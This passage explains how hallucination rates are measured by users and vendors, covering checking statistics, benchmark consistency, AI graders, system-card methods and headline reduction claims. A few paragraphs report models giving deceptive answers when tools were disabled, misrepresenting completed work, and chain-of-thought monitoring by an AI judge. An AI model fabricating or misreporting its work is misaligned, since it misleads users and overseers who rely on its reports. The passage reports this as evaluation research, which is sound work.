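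A user who knows one subject well could test the assistant on it and use the result to judge its answers on other subjects. This works only if the assistant's accuracy is similar across subjects, which people tend to assume. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. The nurse in the example might reason that an assistant that answers nursing questions so well must also answer tax questions well.

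Users discover some errors without trying, as when a recommended restaurant turns out to have closed. Such experience is a fair guide to the assistant's restaurant recommendations, but it gives users little evidence of whether the assistant is right about drug interactions.

### Trying to catch the chatbot out

Some people test an assistant with trick questions instead of waiting for errors to turn up. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked 254 people in the United States to check whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants could ask whatever they liked and flag any issue they saw. Most of their 551 conversations were on topics related to their everyday use.

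In *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction*, participants who probed a chatbot for problems often failed to find the ones they expected. Their trust in it rose afterward, whether or not they had detected an issue, and people who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything. According to the University of Maryland's account of the study, many participants treated their trick questions as a personal audit and took the absence of a glitch as a sign of reliability. A professional tone, quick responses and sources also raised trust, though these cues can mislead.

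Some increase in trust may have been reasonable, since people who expect a chatbot to fail a test learn something in its favour when it passes. But participants held only about two conversations each. If a chatbot misbehaved in one conversation out of ten, about 80% of people would see nothing wrong in two conversations, even if they could recognise every fault. The rise in trust among people who did find a problem is harder to defend, unless they had expected something worse. Participants were looking for bias and unfairness as well as false statements, so the study is only indirect evidence about hallucinations.

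### How many checked answers it takes

Suppose a careful user avoids the problem of unnoticed errors by checking every answer against a reliable source. After 30 answers, all of them have been right. If a share *p* of the assistant's answers are wrong, and errors occur independently of one another, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is

*(1 − p)ⁿ.*

With an error rate of 2%, the chance of 30 right answers in a row is 55%, so the user should expect a clean record. The chance is 21% with an error rate of 5% and 4% with a rate of 10%. By the usual convention, a result counts against a hypothesis if it had less than a 5% chance under that hypothesis. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 with *n* = 30 gives *p* = 9.5%, so the clean record rules out error rates above roughly 10% and is compatible with anything below that.

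A user who checks *n* answers and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the assistant's error rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because, for a small error rate *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* answers is about *e* to the power −*np*, which is about 0.05 when *np* is 3. To rule out an error rate of 1% or higher, a user would need to check 300 answers in a row without finding a mistake.

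Those figures apply only if the user detects every error. A user who reads 30 answers without checking them, and notices one in five errors, has a 55% chance of noticing nothing wrong even if 10% of answers are false.

Small samples are more useful for finding out that an assistant is bad at something. If it gets 40% of questions about local bus times wrong, a user who checks ten answers has only a 0.6% chance of finding no errors.

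Comparing two models takes many more checks, because luck affects both counts. Suppose the old model is wrong 10% of the time and the new one 5%, and the user checks *n* answers from each. The standard error, which measures how far the difference between the two observed rates typically strays from the true difference, is

*√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / n] = √(0.1375 / n).*

To count as statistically significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching that level, the true difference must be larger still, at about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The true difference is 0.05, so

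*n = 2.8² × 0.1375 / 0.05² ≈ 430.*

The same calculation works for other pairs of error rates. The last column assumes five minutes for each check:

| Old and new error rates | Checked answers per model | Checking time per model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 | 16 hours |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 | 36 hours |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 | 190 hours |

The new model makes half as many errors as the old one in every row, but the improvement is harder to detect when both error rates are low. Asking both models the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. In the most favourable case, where the old model also fails every question that the new one fails, about 160 shared questions are enough to tell a 10% error rate from a 5% one. If the two models' errors are unrelated, using the same questions doesn't reduce the number needed.

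These figures are for one kind of question, so a user who wants to know about both health and tax needs a separate sample for each. Hardly anyone will do this for private use. A week of use is very weak evidence that a new model "makes fewer mistakes" unless the old model was poor, though people who say so after a week may be right.

### Why one right answer does not guarantee the next

An assistant can answer a question correctly today and get the same question wrong tomorrow, because it chooses its words partly at random. Small changes in the question's wording can also change the result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 prompts that most people find easy. For example, the assistant has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, or name the colour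 of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture but keep the task equally hard. Four people tried each original without tools, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of them solved its original. On the originals in the final test, people were right 91% of the time and usually took about a minute.

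Eighteen models answered each of the 544 prompts six times, with no web search or other tools. Kelly and colleagues then calculated several scores, of which three matter most here:

- Pass@1 is the share of single answers that are right, which is what most benchmarks report.
- Family pass@4 is the chance that, if the model answers each prompt in a family four times, at least one of the 16 answers is right.
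- The all-attempts score (family pass^4) is the chance that all 16 are right.

Suppose a model answers each of the four prompts in a family six times and makes only one mistake, on the fourth prompt. Its pass@1 for the family is 96% and its family pass@4 is 100%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers to the fourth prompt, and only five of them leave out the wrong answer, so the all-attempts score is 5/15, or 33%.

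| Model | Pass@1 | Family pass@4 | All-attempts score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

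The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but their all-attempts scores averaged 85.8%. Some drop is expected, since if every answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only about 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors clustered on certain prompts. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed all six times, and the rest from prompts it sometimes got right.

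A model's error on one prompt did little to predict which similar prompts it would fail. The prompts were grouped into families of four similar prompts. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families where the model made any error, it failed only one prompt and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. Across all 18 models, 78 of the 108 answers to that prompt were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three prompts combined. A user who had tried only those three would have had little warning about the fourth.

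People also cannot rely on how easy a task seems to them to judge whether an assistant will get it right. Across 19 types of task, those that people found easier tended to be harder for the models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but among the hardest tasks for the models.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. An AI model assigned these causes, and a second model put the share at 72%. Since 58% of the prompts contained images, the models made errors on those at least about twice as often as on text-only prompts. Longer reasoning helped little with images. Gemini 4 Carbon's all-attempts score on vision tasks rose only from 66.8% at its low reasoning setting to 69.9%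 at its high one, while its score on mathematical and symbolic tasks rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. This matters to anyone who photographs a bill or a medicine label and asks an assistant what it says.

The benchmark is much less informative about factual questions. Only 12 of the 544 prompts test whether a model recognises that something never happened or does not exist, and most of the others test perception, counting, reasoning or following rules. The models also had no access to web search, which many people's assistants use for facts. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of a group of earlier models had failed it, so the prompts are harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be. An assistant whose model has a pass@1 of 97% could therefore get more or less than 3% of everyday factual questions wrong.

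Answers to factual questions vary too. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice. Of the questions it got right the first time, it answered about one in seven differently the second time.

*Humanity's First Exam* also shows how imprecise a large test can be. Each model gave 3,264 answers, but the margin of error on GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@1 is still plus or minus 1.5 percentage points, and the ranges for the top five models all overlap. One reason is that repeated answers to similar prompts add less information than answers to unrelated ones. A user who asks an assistant about the same few subjects every day has the same problem and far fewer answers to judge from.

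### When the assistant changes

Even a user who checked enough answers might end up with results for an older product. At five checks a day, 430 answers take almost three months and 2,300 take about fifteen months. Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested in 2026, 16 came out after the researchers had finished writing the prompts in late July. Before the tests began, Google had also retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Companies can also update a model without giving it a new name or telling users.

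Reliability also depends on a model's settings. GPT-6.2 Astra's all-attempts score was 92.4% at the highest reasoning setting tested and 74.3% at the lowest. If someone switches to a faster mode of the same model, their earlier experience may no longer apply.

Outdated experience can make people trust an assistant too little as well as too much. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 in the four months after July 2026, and the all-attempts score rose from 49.7% for 5.1 to 73.7% for 5.2. A user who had learned to ignore what the older version said about photographs would reject more right answers from the newer one.

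## How do vendors measure hallucinations?

A company can check far more answers than a user can, because it can take questions from its customers' past conversations and have AI models grade the answers. It publishes the results in a system card, which reports its tests of a model at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers every step, so it makes a good example.

### From prompts to percentages

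For its main test of GPT-5, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, known as production prompts. GPT-5 answered them with web search on, which is the default in ChatGPT. A second AI model, the grader, then extracted the factual claims from each answer, checked them on the web and marked any errors as major or minor.

Suppose one prompt comes from a buyer in the European Union who wants to return headphones bought online. The grader might mark the answer like this:

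| Claim in the answer | What the grader finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer can cancel within 14 days of delivery | EU rules allow this for most online purchases | Correct |
| The buyer need not give a reason | The rules require none | Correct |
| The refund covers the original standard delivery charge | The rules include it | Correct |
| The seller always pays the return postage | The buyer often has to pay it | Minor error |

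The company then adds up the marks over all the answers. Here is an invented test with only four of them:

| Answer | Claims | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphone returns | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| History of a town | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Recipe | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Visa rules | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Four of the 40 claims are wrong, so the claim-level rate is 10%. Three of the four answers contain an error, but only one contains a major error, so the response-level rate is 75% if all errors count and 25% if only major ones do. For GPT-5, OpenAI counted both minor and major errors in the claim-level rate and only major ones in the response-level rate. Readers therefore cannot work out one rate from the other, even if they know how many claims a typical answer makes.

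Neither rate measures how useful the answers are. If the answer to the visa applicant had been only a suggestion to ask the embassy, it would have contained no claims to mark. The claim-level rate would still be 10%, but the share of answers with any error would fall from 75% to 50%, even though the model had no more information than before.

OpenAI ran a second test on prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact consists of AI-written questions that require detailed answers about particular people, places or things, or about broad concepts. FActScore consists of requests for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's older model o3 graded the answers. It first listed every factual claim relevant to the prompt. OpenAI then divided the claims into batches of ten and gave each batch, with the prompt and the full answer, to an instance of o3, which searched the web and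 marked each claim true, false or unsure.

The company chooses how to count claims marked "unsure". If the grader marks 5 of 100 claims false and another 5 unsure, the error rate is 5% when the unsure claims count as correct and 10% when they count as wrong.

### How far to trust an AI grader

To check its grader for production prompts, OpenAI had people independently judge whether the claims the grader extracted were correct. Their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. This is plausible, since a grader can look up every date, including those a person might accept because they look about right.

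The 75% agreement could be worse than chance or much better, depending on how many of the claims were false. Two judges who each called 90% of claims correct at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while two who each called half of them correct at random would agree on only 50%. The check also started from claims that the grader had already extracted, so it could not reveal false statements that the grader had missed.

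An imperfect grader can still be good enough to compare two models, but it may distort the size of the difference. Suppose a grader catches 80% of false claims and wrongly marks 5% of true claims as errors:

| | True error rate | Real errors caught | False alarms | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 4% | 4.75% | 8.75% |
| New model | 2.5% | 2% | 4.9% | 6.9% |

The new model makes half as many errors, but the measured rate falls by only about a fifth. This is because false alarms make up much of the measured rate for both models, and the number of false alarms hardly changes when the model improves.

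The grader can also make an improvement look larger than it is, if the new model's errors are harder to spot. Suppose the old model makes ten errors and the grader finds nine, while the new one makes eight subtler errors and the grader finds four. The measured number of errors falls by more than half, but the real number falls by only a fifth. To rule this out, a company would have to check its grader on the new model's answers as well as the old one's.

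In the test on LongFact and FActScore, o3 graded its own answers as well as the GPT-5 models' answers. If o3 tends to mark its own mistakes as correct, the test made o3 look too accurate and understated GPT-5's improvement. Web access should limit this problem, because the grader can check each claim against a web page. But it can still be misled by a popular wrong answer, as many participants were in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

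### Web search on and off

OpenAI ran the LongFact and FActScore test twice, once letting the models being tested search the web and once not. The grader could search both times. ChatGPT searches by default, but many requests from developers who build products on OpenAI's models do not use search. The test measures how well a model finds and reports facts when search is on, and how accurately it answers from memory when search is off.

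According to OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, made over five times fewer factual errors than o3, both with and without search. Its own error rate could still differ between the two settings. For example, suppose an old model gets 5% of claims wrong with search and 30% without, while a new one gets 1% and 6% wrong. The new model makes a fifth as many errors in each setting, but its claims are six times as likely to be false when search is off.

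Search can also fail while the model is using it. OpenAI tested this but reported the results under "deception" instead of "hallucinations". In one test, it disabled the model's browsing tools or made them return error codes, and o3 gave a deceptive response 61% of the time, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking. In another, it asked questions about images it had removed, and the rates were 87% and 9%. A made-up description of a missing image is also a hallucination, but someone who compared only the hallucination sections of two cards would miss these results.

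OpenAI still runs a test of this kind. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it set tasks that would normally need a search, made the search tool unavailable and counted how often the final answer did not mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra.

### Short factual questions

Short questions are easier to grade than long answers. Each question in SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 that Kalai and colleagues used, has one correct answer. OpenAI gave its models the questions without web search and reported the share they got right and the share they got wrong. The remainder is roughly the share they declined to answer, and dividing the wrong answers by all attempted answers gives the last column:

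| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |

OpenAI calls the share of questions a model answers wrongly its hallucination rate. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-nano has a lower rate (31%) than gpt-5-thinking (40%), although it answers far fewer questions correctly. When it does answer, it is wrong about three times in four. Readers need at least two of the first three columns to tell whether a model has a lower rate because it gets more answers right or because it declines to answer more often.

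Anyone can repeat a test on public questions, and the grader only has to compare a short answer with the correct one. But SimpleQA questions are obscure, and an assistant with web search could look many of them up, so a 40% error rate doesn't show how often ChatGPT is wrong in everyday use. The test is also a poor measure of accuracy in long answers, where a model may get the main fact right and a detail wrong. The public questions may also end up in a later model's training text, which would raise its score on them more than on similar questions.

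Even so, OpenAI used SimpleQA as its hallucination test in a later card about how GPT-5 handles sensitive conversations. It referred readers to the original GPT-5 card for its newer methods.

### Real conversations

Production prompts are closer to what people ask. They include vague wording, typing errors and follow-up questions that a benchmark's writers might not think of. Of the usual kinds of prompts, only a random sample of production prompts can be used to estimate how often users get wrong answers, provided the grader is accurate.

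A response-level rate calculated over all conversations depends on how many of them involve facts, because people also ask chatbots to rewrite emails or suggest names for a dog. Suppose 30 of 100 conversations involve facts and the assistant makes an error in 6 of them. The rate is 6% over all the conversations and 20% over the 30 that involve facts. The 20% figure is more relevant to someone who uses an assistant mainly to look things up.

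OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, includes a "factuality heavy" prompt set, which it describes as representative of ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts. It also includes two other sets, one of conversations that users had flagged and one of high-stakes questions.

The main drawback of production prompts is that they are private, so outsiders cannot see whether the sample is fair. Users did not write them for publication, and removing names does not always make a conversation anonymous. The prompts also come from one company's users, so a hallucination rate from ChatGPT conversations is not comparable with a rate from another company's product, whose users may ask harder or easier questions.

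### Conversations that users flagged

User-flagged prompts are conversations in which someone reported a factual error in an earlier model's answer. OpenAI removes identifying details and gives the same conversations to the new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports how often the new model makes any factual error in these conversations and how often it repeats the error the user reported.

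These prompts show whether a company has dealt with known failures, but choosing them because an older model failed on them favors the new model. For example, an old and a new model might each be wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, with unrelated errors. The new model would be wrong on about 10 of the 100 questions that the old model got wrong. The old model might be wrong on 60 of them if it answered again, since its answers vary from one attempt to the next. The new model would then appear to make one-sixth as many errors, even though the two are equally accurate over the full 1,000.

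The size of this bias in OpenAI's comparisons depends on which models made the errors that users flagged. The bias is largest if all the flagged conversations come from the baseline model. If they come from several older models, the comparison is fairer, although the baseline may still share more of those models' mistakes than the new model does. OpenAI says only that the conversations come from users of its "prior models".

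Whether a new model repeats a reported error is an even narrower measure. If a user complained that a biography gave the wrong birthplace, the new model can correct the birthplace but invent a university degree. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the reported errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer factual errors overall on the same conversations.

Flagged prompts also cover only errors that somebody noticed and reported. People miss many errors on subjects they do not know, so the set probably overrepresents mistakes that are easy to spot or in users' own fields. A new model could do well on it and still make as many errors as before on the subjects where users are least able to catch them.

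### High-stakes questions

The high-stakes set in OpenAI's August 2026 card consists of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two models in the August update, made over 60% fewer factual errors on these prompts but only about 30% fewer on the other two sets. A separate high-stakes set is useful because another model could easily improve less on these prompts than on the others, and an average over all topics would not show it.

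OpenAI chose difficult medical questions for the set, so the rates do not measure how often an assistant is wrong about ordinary ones. The rates also give every error the same weight, so a wrong dose and a wrong year of publication each count as one false claim. The GPT-5 card separated major errors from minor ones, but the August 2026 description does not mention this distinction, and its response-level rate counts any answer that contains a factual error.

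An answer can also be dangerous without containing a false claim. If someone asks about a painkiller and the assistant leaves out a serious interaction with another drug, a grader that checks only the claims in the answer will find nothing wrong. OpenAI tests health advice separately with HealthBench, which awards points for meeting criteria on a checklist and so can penalise omissions. Long answers tend to meet more of the criteria, so OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length.

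Response-level hallucination rates, by contrast, rise with answer length. In the earlier example, where each claim had a 2% chance of being false, cutting an answer from 20 claims to 15 would lower its chance of containing an error from 33% to 26%. OpenAI doesn't describe adjusting its hallucination rates for length. On HealthBench prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in July averaged 1,764 characters, 24% fewer than GPT-5.5's. If its answers to user-flagged prompts were shorter too, this could explain some or all of the slight drop in errors. Length is less likely to explain GPT-6 Astra's improvement over Sol in September, since Astra's HealthBench answers were almost exactly as long as Sol's. Claim-level rates would show whether the models made fewer errors per claim, but OpenAI mentions only response-level rates in its descriptions of the July and September tests.

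### How OpenAI's reporting changed

OpenAI's published tests have moved from representative conversations towards deliberately difficult ones:

| Date | Release | Prompts in the hallucination tests |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Representative production prompts, LongFact, FActScore, SimpleQA |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Representative production prompts |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | User-flagged |
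| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 update for ChatGPT | Factuality-heavy, user-flagged, high-stakes |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | User-flagged |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna update; GPT-6.1 Terra | User-flagged |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT | User-flagged, other factual, high-stakes (as reported) |

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI still measured hallucinations on prompts "representative of real ChatGPT production conversations", using an AI grader that could search the web. By July 2026, it was using conversations that users had flagged and warning that these were not representative of ChatGPT traffic. In September, it strengthened the warning, saying that it expected error rates on these prompts to be much higher than in everyday use and that they should not be read as everyday rates. OpenAI's October cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),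 each have only one test under the hallucinations heading, and it uses cases flagged by users.

The August 2026 card has a similar warning for all three of its prompt sets, including the factuality-heavy one. OpenAI says it chose difficult prompts to get "a sensitive research signal over time", which is a good reason. By the calculation in the previous section, detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 checked answers per model, while detecting a fall from 40% to 20% takes only about 80. Developers can therefore find out sooner whether a change helped by using prompts on which their models often fail.

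Users want to know how often the assistant will be wrong when they ask it something. A test on difficult prompts doesn't measure this, and the results for GPT-6.2 suggest that an improvement on such a test may not carry over to easier prompts. OpenAI began releasing the model in ChatGPT on 23 November 2026. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) describes it as a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for conversation.

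*GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's system card, that GPT-6.2 hallucinated much less often than GPT-6 Sol on prompts where users had earlier reported factual errors. The two models had similar error rates on other factual questions and on difficult medical, legal and financial ones. OpenAI again said that the tests do not show how often errors occur in everyday use. Schock's article is a second-hand account produced with AI tools, and it gives no figures.

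If the account is right, there are at least two possible explanations. OpenAI may have fixed the kinds of errors users report without making the model more accurate in general. Or the gain may come partly from selection, since a new model will tend to do better than an old one on questions chosen because an older model failed them. Either way, a person who asks about tax or medicine has little reason to trust GPT-6.2 more than its predecessor, although someone who saw only the result for flagged prompts would have concluded the opposite.

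Readers also cannot simply join the results from successive cards into one trend, because the prompt sets differ. OpenAI notes that it tests the latest versions of its older models, so their scores may not match those published at launch. It also sometimes corrects a card. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores because it had set up the original tests incorrectly.

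### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI uses another method, called deployment simulation, to try to forecast how a new model will behave after release. It takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. An AI judge then labels the replacements for various kinds of bad behaviour. If the judge labels 20 in 100,000 as harassment, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release.

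To test GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.5. It sampled uniformly from conversations that had no images or other media and whose users allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Leaving out images matters for accuracy because the models that Kelly and colleagues tested made many of their errors on pictures.

OpenAI can measure how realistic the replay is by having GPT-5.5 answer its own old conversations again and comparing the results with what it did originally. In the simulation that covered misaligned behaviour, including fabricated facts, the median error was a factor of 1.5. An error of that size would turn a real rate of 100 in 100,000 into an estimate of either 150 or about 67. For disallowed content such as harassment, the median error was a factor of 1.2.

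OpenAI compares models using a simulation of each, so that any distortion caused by the replay affects both. It calls a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it does not correct for the number of behaviours it tests. If it tested ten unrelated behaviours and none had changed, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 65%. Among the changes that passed this test, GPT-5.6 Sol concealed its uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often.

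Both of those affect how far a user can rely on an answer, but neither is a hallucination rate. The closest category is fabricated facts. OpenAI did not consider the increases it saw there in the simulation especially risky, because fabricated facts were very rare overall and the judge for that category has lower precision, so a larger share of the cases it flags are false alarms. This is common when the event being measured is rare. Suppose 20 answers in 100,000 contain a fabricated fact, and the judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It will flag about 120 answers, about 100 of them wrongly.

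The low rate of fabricated facts also doesn't mean that factual errors are rare. OpenAI looks for misaligned behaviour by having the judge read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The judge can catch a knowingly invented citation if the reasoning reveals it, but will probably miss a wrong date for a battle, because the reasoning is unlikely to show any doubt.

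The replay has limits even with a perfect judge. The earlier part of each conversation still contains the old model's answers and the user's reactions to them, while people who talk to the new model from the start may take the conversation in a different direction. People's questions also change over time. The best check would be to compare each forecast with what happened after release. OpenAI could not do this fairly for its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed its simulation too much. It said it would prioritize such comparisons in future cards.

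Users want to know how often an assistant gets facts wrong in everyday use. A company could estimate this by replaying a representative sample of conversations and passing the new answers to a grader that checks facts on the web. OpenAI's August 2025 test of GPT-5 on representative prompts came close to this.

### What other companies measure

Anthropic divides the answers of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it restricted to selected organisations in April 2026, into right, wrong and unsure. Like the two SimpleQA scores, this helps show why a new model gives fewer wrong answers than an older one. If it gives as many right answers, it has probably become better at recognising what it does not know. If it also gives fewer right answers, it may just be more cautious.

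Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, introduced in December 2024, tests whether a model can answer a request faithfully from a supplied document alone, rather than from its own knowledge. Three AI models, made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, judge the answers, so that no single company's model decides the score. The judges also disqualify answers that don't properly address the request, which stops a model from scoring well by saying very little. A high score is good evidence that a model will accurately summarize a contract the user pastes in, but weak evidence that it will correctly answer questions asked without a document. In December 2025, Google added separate tests of stored knowledge, web search and images.

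xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, used two kinds of prompts when it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025: information-seeking questions from its own users, and the biographies in FActScore. OpenAI had used FActScore a few months earlier with o3 as the grader. Unless two companies use the same grader and the same search settings, though, their rates on the same biographies are not comparable.

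The tests by OpenAI and Google differ in almost every respect that affects the result:

| Vendor | Prompts | Who or what marks the answers | Web search for the model under test | Are the prompts public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | Representative ChatGPT conversations | AI grader with web access | On | No |
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | LongFact and FActScore | o3 with web access | On and off | Yes |
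| OpenAI (GPT-5) | SimpleQA | Comparison with a known answer | Off | Yes |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.6, August) | Factuality-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes conversations | AI grader with web access | Not specified | No |
| Google (FACTS Grounding) | Requests about a supplied document | Three AI judges from different companies | Not needed | About half |

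## What does a claim of "50 percent fewer hallucinations" say?

When a company announces that a new model makes 50% fewer errors, it is comparing two models on one test. Users can't work out from the percentage alone how often either model is wrong. OpenAI made the comparisons below in its launch posts and system cards between August 2025 and August 2026. ChatGPT now uses GPT-6.2, so these claims are no longer current, but they show that similar percentage reductions can leave users with quite different error rates.

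| Date | New model | Compared with | Reduction reported by OpenAI | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | 26% in false claims, 44% in answers with a major error | Representative of ChatGPT |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 30% in answers with an error | Queries from ChatGPT |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | 33% in false claims, 18% in answers with an error | User-flagged |
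| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 23% in false claims, 3% in answers with an error | User-flagged |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% in false claims | High-stakes |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% in false claims | User-flagged |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 60% in error rates | Factuality-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes |

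The model gpt-5-main was the fast version of GPT-5 and answered most questions in ChatGPT. OpenAI later called its fast models "Instant" and the ones that reason before answering "Thinking".

### Relative and absolute reductions

A relative reduction is the fall in the error rate as a share of the old rate. A drop from 40% of claims being false to 20% is a 50% reduction, and so is a drop from 2% to 1%. The absolute reduction, which is the old rate minus the new one, is 20 percentage points in the first case and one point in the second. The remaining error rate matters most to a user. If one claim in five is still false, most answers need checking, even if the previous model was much worse.

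Readers can work out both kinds of reduction for some of OpenAI's claims. The GPT-5 system card gives the rates for GPT-5 in a chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. For GPT-5.2, the launch post *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists the share of answers without errors.

| Comparison | Old rate | New rate | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
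| GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, false claims | 12.9% | 9.6% | 26% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, answers with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 44% | 9.0 points |
| o3 to gpt-5-thinking, false claims | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% | 8.2 points |
| o3 to gpt-5-thinking, answers with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% | 17.2 points |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, answers with an error, with search | 8.8% | 6.1% | 31% | 2.7 points |
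| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, answers with an error, without search | 12.7% | 12.0% | 6% | 0.7 points |

The "30% less common" figure in the GPT-5.2 post comes from a test with search turned on. That setting is more relevant for most ChatGPT users, but someone using an app that runs the same model without search would get one fewer faulty answer in about 140. OpenAI also ran the test at the highest reasoning effort, so the reduction may be different at a faster setting.

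OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day as that launch post, describes GPT-5.2 Thinking much more modestly, as "on par with (or slightly better) than its predecessors". The two descriptions are compatible, partly because the card also covers a model older than GPT-5.1. Lyubimova, writing for an AI news site, reports the card's figures for answers with at least one major error as 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2 therefore gave 34% fewer such answers than GPT-5.1 but only 21% fewer than GPT-5, so part of the headline improvement came from reversing the increase in errors between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

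When errors are already rare, even a large relative reduction makes little difference. With search on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas that OpenAI examined separately, including law and finance. If that rate is the share of claims that are false, as in the GPT-5 card, halving it would remove fewer than one false claim per 200 claims. The 52.5% reduction for GPT-5.5 Instant was measured on deliberately difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, against a faster model that probably made more errors than GPT-5.2 Thinking. Someone with an ordinary legal question shouldn't expect to notice an improvement that large.

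### From false claims to faulty answers

OpenAI sometimes reports the reduction in false claims and sometimes the reduction in answers that contain one. Suppose a share *p* of claims is false, errors occur independently, and each answer makes *n* claims. The chance that every claim in an answer is true is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the share of answers with at least one false claim is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

According to Lyubimova, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were false. At about seven claims per answer, the formula gives 5.5% of answers with at least one false claim, close to the reported 5.8%. The match is partly luck, because the figure of seven claims comes from gpt-5-thinking in the August 2025 test and the 5.8% covers only major errors.

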